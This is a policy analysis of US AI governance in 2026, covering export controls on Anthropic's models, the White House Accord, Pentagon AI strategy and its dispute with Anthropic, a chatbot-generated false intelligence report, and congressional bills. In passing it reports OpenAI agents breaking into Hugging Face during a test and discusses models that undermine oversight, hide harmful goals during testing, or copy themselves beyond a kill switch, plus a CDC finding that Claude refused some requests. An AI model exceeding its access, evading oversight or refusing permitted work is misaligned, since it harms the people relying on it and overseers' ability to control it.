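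Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* found no earlier case of a government using one on a particular frontier model.

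It is doubtful that letting someone use a chatbot counts as an export. The rules cover the "release" of technology, which would almost certainly include handing over a model's weights. But people who use Fable 5 send and receive text without seeing its weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau advised that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many members think it lacks that power.

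Commerce's best answer is probably that access may slowly give away the technology through distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. It argues that engineers can also, with much effort, work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay notes that Lutnick used a provision about military intelligence in a few hostile countries to shut out foreigners from every country, and it calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

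Commerce began to relax the licence requirement before any court had ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later, a second letter from Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, the public version, which still needed a licence at the end of June. The version with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first, which makes sense if the government was worried about who was using the model, but not if it thought the model might act dangerously by itself.

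Emil Michael of the Pentagon has cited the episode as proof that the president can act within hours. He is right about the speed, but the order worked because Anthropic obeyed it and because foreigners were using the model. Controls on foreign access would not stop a company's American employees from training a more powerful model or running it in their own data centre. They would not have helped a month later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A developer might also comply at first, then challenge the order in court and win, which would leave the president without this power the next time.

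Members of Congress wanted to know how the power would be used in future. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks who decides whether to restore access, by what criteria, and whether other developers will get similar letters. Anthropic had itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly use of existing powers, in which the bureau would publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so that developers would know the rule in advance.

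### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company promises controls to monitor its models, during training and use, for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems. An independent outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

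The Accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks these promises. It says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time", although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving them legal force. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Biden also obtained voluntary safety promises from leading AI companies in 2023, but the Accord is better structured because it makes particular people responsible for checking.

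Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed the same day, changes the terms the government uses and requires nothing of developers. It could matter later because it asks the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". Mondaq points out that many contracts, grants and reporting rules rely on the current legal definition of AI, so a new one might change what they cover.

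Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton leads it, and its other members include Michael, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It must consult companies, consumers and religious organisations. Its report is due within 120 days, which means early February 2027 if that period began with Trump's announcement.

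The Force has also told AI laboratories to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning has little legal backing, because Congress has not required AI developers to report such incidents. Ferguson may be the member best placed to enforce anything, since his commission can act against companies that deceive the public. It might bring a case against a company that promised an audit and never held one. However, it would be punishing the false promise, so a company could avoid that risk by promising less.

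On 3 December members of the Force met the six companies to set dates. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it owns. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

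The companies are therefore hiring auditors a month before they have to say what the auditors will check. Some overlap is harmless, and an experienced auditor could help write good standards, but one who depends on the company for fees could also help write easy ones. The controls are most relevant to the extinction warnings, because the White House says they should monitor the "alignment" of models and ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". That fairly describes what went wrong at Hugging Face. Trump still rejects the fear that AI could destroy humanity, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz notes in its report on the meeting.

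The Justice Department's task force deals mainly with crime. Under a memorandum of 13 October, which the department made public on 5 November, it must coordinate investigations involving AI, recommend priorities for prosecutors and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". The National Law Review notes that prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open a case or bring charges, which could slow them down. The task force will also write guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures. If prosecutors were more lenient towards companies with good controls, developers would have a legal reason to keep their promises in the Accord, at least where a crime was possible.

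### Which danger does each measure address?

| Measure | Loss of control | Cyber or biological misuse | Race with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Partly, by giving officials early notice | Yes | Little |
| Order on testing, June 2026 | Only indirectly | Cyber | Yes, by strengthening US defences |
| Memorandum on security agencies, June 2026 | Only in the government's own systems | Partly, by helping companies prevent theft | Yes, its main aim |
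| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | No | Cyber | Yes, by keeping models from rivals |
| Accord, September 2026 | Yes, but without enforcement | Yes | Little |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Possibly, through incident reports and its study | Yes | Yes, part of its mandate |
| Justice Department task force, October 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, by protecting US technology |

Measures against misuse, such as better network security, can still reduce the danger from runaway AI. Preventing the theft of a model's weights helps too, since thieves may care less about safety than the developer does. But none of these measures requires a company to show that it can control a model before training a more capable one. People who expect catastrophe from a misaligned superintelligence consider that requirement the most important.

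The race has also shaped the policy less consistently than Trump's speeches suggest. The export controls took an American company's best models away from American customers. The administration was willing to interrupt the race in this way to guard against a danger it could describe in terms of foreign hackers.

### The case for voluntary rules

The administration's main argument is that the United States leads in AI because the government has refused to impose burdensome rules on its companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a similar argument to the UN Security Council in September, when he urged governments not to create new international bodies that could hold back innovation.

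A better argument for voluntary agreements, and one that depends less on the race, is that the government needs to know what developers know, and it will learn more from companies that cooperate than from companies that are fighting a rule in court. Voluntary agreements are also quick. The Accord's signatories are due to have auditors three months after signing, while Congress has spent years without passing a broad law on AI.

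These agreements may also be less voluntary than they look. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter to Anthropic, another developer said it had shown the government its new models and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. Mayer Brown reports that the company called this a short-term step and the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. The company may have had its own good reasons to agree, but it had also just seen what could happen to a company that released first.

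Critics reply that this system makes the government depend on the companies' assurances. A developer decides whether to show the NSA a model, writes the standards for its own controls, chooses and pays its auditor, and decides what to report as an incident. Even an honest company can give a false assurance, as OpenAI might have done when it did not know its agents were inside Hugging Face.

Public companies also choose and pay their auditors, and investors still find the audits useful. But the law requires those audits and punishes false accounts, and a federal board inspects the auditors. The Accord provides for auditors without these legal requirements, penalties or inspections. California has begun to fill one of these gaps with new laws that, according to Crowell & Moring, create a process for validating AI auditors.

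The threat of sudden export controls does not solve this problem, because officials can only threaten a company over a danger they have heard about. The threat may even make the problem worse, because a developer that finds a hole in its safeguards could now lose a product overnight by telling the government, while a competitor that finds the hole has a reason to call the White House. Developers would take less of a risk by being honest if a published rule set out the consequences.

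The companies also face antitrust risk if they try to do more than the government asks. The Accord commits them to meeting regularly to set standards, but plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development. The government can encourage companies to agree on safety, but the Accord is a single unenforceable page and gives them little protection if a court later finds that their agreement violated antitrust law.

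## How does the military weigh speed against reliability in its own AI?

The Pentagon buys the same frontier models that the warnings are about. In a six-page strategy dated 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, explained how he wants to use them (Department of War, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memos, which Hegseth followed with a speech on 12 January.

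### The January strategy

Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force and started seven projects, each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another, GenAI.mil, gives leading commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff at every level of classification. Hegseth also wants the Pentagon to have each new model running within 30 days of its public release, and told buyers to make this a primary criterion in choosing suppliers.

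Much of the strategy deals with what Hegseth calls "blockers", which include contracting and hiring rules, security approvals for new software, and "test and evaluation and certification". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must report every month on how quickly the seven projects deploy their systems, but Hegseth did not order a similar monthly report on how often the systems make mistakes. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

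The military has good reasons to adopt AI quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thinks the department has long used too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). Slow approval can also make soldiers less safe. In Ukraine, both sides have had to change their drones' software repeatedly as the enemy learned to jam the drones, and an army that took two years to approve each change would send out drones that no longer worked.

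Hegseth writes in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This could mean that the military should use AI systems even if they may not do what their users intend. But officials also use "alignment" to mean agreement between offices or policies, and Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" that way elsewhere in the strategy. He may only have been telling staff not to wait until everyone agrees.

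He applied the same judgement to every use of AI. That judgement is probably right for a chatbot that drafts supply requests, where a mistake might waste an hour of someone's time, but it is much less obviously right for a system that identifies targets, where a mistake could kill allied soldiers or start a war. The acceptable delay depends on what the system does, and the strategy gives commanders little help in deciding how much to accept.

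In September 2026 Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command will probably give autonomous weapons a senior officer to argue for money and staff, so it will matter more whether someone outside the command can say a weapon is not ready.

### The checks on military AI

The main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive allows such weapons but requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and before use. Some defensive systems, such as those that protect a crewed ship from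 incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, are exempt from this approval because people cannot react quickly enough.

Hegseth's strategy does not mention or repeal the directive. But the directive is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive parts of it. Hegseth also told the Pentagon's chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, which would alert members if the Pentagon weakened it but would not prevent the Pentagon from doing so.

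Hegseth weakened testing more clearly in May 2025, when he cut the office that oversees operational tests to 46 government staff, about half its previous size. In these tests, troops try out a weapon in realistic conditions. Congress created the office and requires operational tests of major weapons, so the board cannot waive them. But a chatbot on an analyst's computer is not a major weapon, and most of the rules for testing it are the Pentagon's own, which it can waive.

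The rules on nuclear weapons are stricter. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that people should control that decision. A month later, Congress used the NDAA for fiscal 2025 to make it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The strategy does not change this law, and the board cannot waive it.

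Congress's version is narrower than Biden's because it barely addresses the information a president receives before deciding. A person could make every nuclear decision and still rely on a false warning from an AI system.

### What Anthropic refused

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide when a model is reliable enough for a particular use. Most of the details come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the emails and statements both sides submitted.

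Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

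Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also objected to surveillance, partly on legal grounds. An agency can lawfully buy or collect many separate pieces of information about a person, but combining them for everyone used to require a large staff. AI can do that cheaply, and Anthropic argued that existing law did not anticipate this.

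At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

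Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

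### The argument over who decides

The Pentagon's best argument is that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a weapon, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a commander faces uncertainty if the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over how the military may lawfully use it. Nobody would want to call a supplier for permission during a missile attack, but Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

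Anthropic could not have enforced its limits by switching Claude off. Lin found that once the military has a model on its systems, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. She wrote that the Pentagon had largely abandoned its claim that the company had a back door.

The Pentagon still had some reason for concern about future versions. Under Hegseth's strategy, it would replace its models frequently, and Anthropic would train each replacement. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A military user might encounter a similar refusal at a much worse moment. The Pentagon could best protect itself by testing each new model thoroughly before using it, but Hegseth had put testing on his list of blockers.

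Anthropic's best argument is that it knew how its model failed and was telling its customer. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier if it wanted one without these limits. An engine manufacturer can similarly warn an air force that its engine is unsafe above a certain speed without claiming authority over military operations. The comparison fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, where Anthropic was also making a political judgement about what the government should be allowed to do.

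WFMD reports that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little. But a person who switches on an autonomous weapon is involved in some sense, even if the weapon then chooses its own targets. Directive 3000.09 permits such weapons, and the Pentagon can change the directive without asking Congress. Changing a contract on its own would have been harder, which is probably why both sides cared so much about the contract.

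Michael later described the restrictions more broadly, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description does not match the two limits in Lin's account, and weapons development covers far more than letting Claude choose whom to kill.

### Two designations and two courts

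Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because Hegseth had used two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk.

| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage or other subversion | Sabotage or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
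| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |

Lin ruled that Anthropic was not an adversary and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising official policy. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found the much broader measures unlawful, including Hegseth's ban on contractors doing even unrelated business with Anthropic. She also noted that the government was discussing using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work while calling the company a security risk.

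The appeals court reached the opposite result under the broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which can count as manipulating the product whatever the company's motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The judges attributed the ban to the failed contract talks rather than Anthropic's public statements, noting that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company published its criticisms.

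In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage and malicious changes the law lists beside it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the majority's reading could cover any supplier that can update its software or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

The ruling could also affect the safety training that developers use to make models refuse dangerous requests. Under the majority's reasoning, some of this training could count as a supply chain risk if it blocks something the Pentagon wants to do. A court would probably not apply that reasoning to a model's refusal to help terrorists build a biological weapon. But a developer that trained a model to stop and ask a person before attacking might now worry about losing its military contracts.

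On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's claim that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The case remained open in late November, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its contractors' military work.

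### Other suppliers

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that the military agreed in February to use Grok, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, and reached agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May. Before the dispute became public, the Pentagon had planned to put Grok on classified networks.

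Claude was hard to replace. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove it. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. By November, Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

It is sensible for the military to have several suppliers so that it depends less on any one company. But nothing in the dispute shows that the replacements are more reliable for autonomous weapons. In court, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden from its users. Hegseth's point that other suppliers had never raised these concerns would be reassuring only if they had tested their models for such uses and found them safe. Suppliers may now be less willing to report similar problems, having seen a competitor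 lose its contracts after insisting on limits.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

CNN, citing four anonymous sources, reported on 18 September 2026 that an intelligence report written with AI had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says the Pentagon and the regional command involved did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, so some details may be wrong.

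In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former official told CNN that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel*.

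The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst made the error more dangerous by using AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sending it out. Officers tend to trust reports in that format because they expect trained people to have checked the claims. They might have questioned the answer if they had known it came from a chatbot.

Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered how the analyst had produced it and that the claim about the cargo was wrong. One source told CNN, "It almost started a war." That may be an exaggeration, since China might have responded to a boarding with protests rather than force, but a boarding would still have been a very serious incident between two nuclear powers.

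American intelligence has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 it wrongly claimed that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and the ship spent weeks in a standoff before an inspection found none. The public evidence doesn't show whether analysts who use chatbots make more errors than analysts who don't. To find out, the Pentagon would have to count the errors of both groups.

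AI makes it much easier to produce a convincing report quickly. Suppose 1% of the Pentagon's three million staff each asked a chatbot one question about intelligence every day, and one answer in a thousand contained a serious error. That would still produce 30 serious errors a day. Someone would catch most of them, but the checks would have to catch every error about a Chinese ship or a missile launch.

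Directive 3000.09 would probably not have helped, because no autonomous weapon was involved. People asked the question, sent the report and prepared the operation. It would be more useful to label AI-generated claims, link each one to the original evidence, and have a second analyst check that evidence before anyone acts on the claim. The Hindustan Times reports that the government has no single set of standards for verifying these tools' output.

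### Does this have anything to do with extinction?

The chatbot caused this incident by giving a wrong answer that people believed, which took neither a goal of its own nor superhuman abilities. CNN presented this as a more immediate danger than AI "going out of control". An official can therefore dismiss the extinction warnings, as Michael did when he spoke of a "doom loop", and still want much better checks on military AI, because even a commander who cares only about beating China needs to know what is on a Chinese ship.

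The government has already accepted part of the argument behind the warnings. Lin listed it as undisputed that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that this risk grows when the models act with little human supervision. These points are much weaker than the claim that AI could kill everyone, but they are a good reason to test an AI agent carefully before letting it manage a battle.

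Independent tests, records of what a system did, and enough time for a person to question its advice would help guard against both ordinary mistakes and misaligned agents. The officials who stopped the boarding had time to look again because a cargo ship moves slowly. A president who received a false warning of a nuclear attack might have only minutes. If a fast AI system took over more of the steps leading to that warning, people could have fewer chances to notice the error.

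But the two dangers can call for different policies. If the main problem is that chatbots give wrong answers, a newer and more accurate model may be part of the solution, which supports Hegseth's 30-day rule. Someone worried about loss of control would want more time to examine a new model before connecting it to weapons, because a more capable model could also be better at hiding a harmful goal during tests.

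## What have the warnings changed in Congress and at the polls?

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior defence officials to plan for AI systems more advanced than any that then existed, including artificial general intelligence (AGI) (text in AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in a separate bill that July (U.S. Congress, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lists the committee among its successes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

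This is probably the easiest way for a warning to become law, because a committee that writes a report forbids nobody from doing anything.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and write a policy for evaluating and adopting such systems. It must also consider how commanders would stay in charge, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence".

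That last duty covers part of the loss-of-control problem, but only within the Pentagon's own systems. On threats, Congress asked only about adversaries who use advanced AI. Neither provision covers an American company that loses control of its own model, though the committee could still discuss that case in its forecasts. Congress also left AGI undefined, so the committee could plan for anything from a very good office assistant to something close to superintelligence.

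In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, suggested questions for the committee in a letter to Pete Hegseth. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) contains the full letter. Banks asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that it caused "rapid capability amplification", another name for recursive self-improvement. He also asked whether this could give one side an enduring lead and how the United States would notice if China were close to it, but not whether either side could control the result.

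Some of his questions would also be useful to people worried about control. He asked, for example, how to find a secret Chinese data centre from its power supply, cooling or chip purchases. Inspectors would need much the same methods to check whether China was keeping an agreement to slow down.

The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, which must meet at least every three months. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by the end of June that the committee existed or had met. The law does not require an announcement, so it may have met privately. They point out that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Its members already have demanding jobs, so they may leave the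 work to subordinates who can draft a report but cannot settle a dispute between the Army and the Air Force.

The Pentagon neglected a similar body. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of its 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The council had no charter setting how often it should meet, whereas the steering committee's meeting schedule is set by law.

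In the same NDAA, Congress also told the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses. The method is due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. Developers will have released several more generations of models by then. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year do not count as major, though Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users.

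### Bills to test, audit or ban frontier AI

Congress has imposed no comparable duties on the companies that develop frontier models. Three bills show how differently members would do it:

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | How it addresses loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before release | Names it as a danger to test for |
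| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports | Could reveal it, if auditors look for it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until safety rules exist | Tries to prevent it by stopping the work |

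None of them was law by early December 2026, and all three will expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Hawley and Blumenthal treat loss of control most clearly as a security matter. They list it beside foreign adversaries' use of AI as a weapon, and define it to include a system that undermines attempts to oversee it or shut it down. Their proposal gives the testing to the Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons and has laboratories that can do classified tests, and not to the Pentagon, which Blumenthal has accused of avoiding the question. A developer that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The proposal's main weakness is that testing before release may come too late, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

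A House bill of July 2026, known as the "kill switch" bill, concerns the ability to shut down an AI system. Requiring this is sensible, but someone has to know when to use the switch, and OpenAI's researchers did not during the Hugging Face break-in. A switch in the developer's data centre would also do little to stop a model that had copied itself to other computers.

Obernolte and Trahan's bill would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Their first draft, in June, was 269 pages long. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it would have required published safety plans and an outside audit twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little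 about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The bill is still a considerable change for Obernolte. In 2024 he chaired a House task force that favoured an incremental approach with separate rules for each sector, according to Mondaq's *Summary Of The Bipartisan House Task Force Report On Artificial Intelligence*. His June draft came before the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so neither can explain the change.

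Sanders and Casar would go furthest. They also want a new cabinet-level agency to oversee AI, Common Dreams reports. Their bill comes closest to what many people who expect extinction are asking for. But nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so officials would have to enforce the ban through something they can measure, such as computing power, and would have to stop some harmless projects as a result.

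Members of Congress responded quickly to Coxon's warning in September. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said he was drafting a bill on catastrophic AI risks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The Korea Daily reports that Hawley demanded details of the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI, and that Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for immediate legislation. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* says the proposed rules would create a new review procedure and put human judgment at the centre of decisions by autonomous systems.

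Geoffrey Hinton briefed lawmakers that month. He has since been quoted as saying that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. The warnings got the attention of both parties' leaders, but three months later Congress had passed no law that required anything of a frontier developer.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The next NDAA is the most likely place for new AI rules, but Congress may not pass it in time. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212. A Senate committee had approved a different version, but senators fell well short of the 60 votes they needed to start debating it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November. The text was still unsettled in early December, and if Congress does not pass it by 3 January, the new Congress will have to start again. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms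 And The National Security Outlook* (2026) names the level of defence spending and possible military action against Iran as the hardest disputes, so AI is not the main obstacle.

The two versions differ on autonomous weapons. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, which would have to include a way to identify who authorises, supervises and can stop an attack. The Senate committee's version would write much of the Pentagon's current policy, Directive 3000.09, into law, giving Congress more control over it. But the Senate text does not specify what happens to the Pentagon's power to waive the directive in urgent cases. In a June memorandum, Trump told Hegseth to revise the directive within 90 days, so it may have changed by the time Congress passes a law.

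The drafts also contain provisions on reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon and on using AI agents at greater scale and speed. Incident reporting could be the more valuable of the two, because Congress might then hear about a case like the false report on the Chinese ship from the Pentagon rather than from CNN.

Neither draft, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it, would require a company to show that it can control a frontier model. Members have made more progress on keeping chips from China, since it is much easier to win votes for restricting Chinese buyers than for restricting American developers. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, and the full House has passed another on renting computing power remotely. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff,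 2026) reports that a proposed Senate amendment to the defence bill would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an effort to protect AI companies from some antitrust claims. Depending on its terms, an exemption could let rival developers agree to delay a dangerous model without risking a lawsuit, but it could also help them agree on prices.

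### The case against a new law

Opponents of new legislation have a good argument that a technical standard can be out of date before Congress finishes voting on it. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations already looks doubtful. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, one of China's best models of 2025, with less than a sixth of that amount, so an American developer that became equally efficient could escape the Act altogether. An official with the power to change the threshold could fix this, but would also have more power to favour one company over another.

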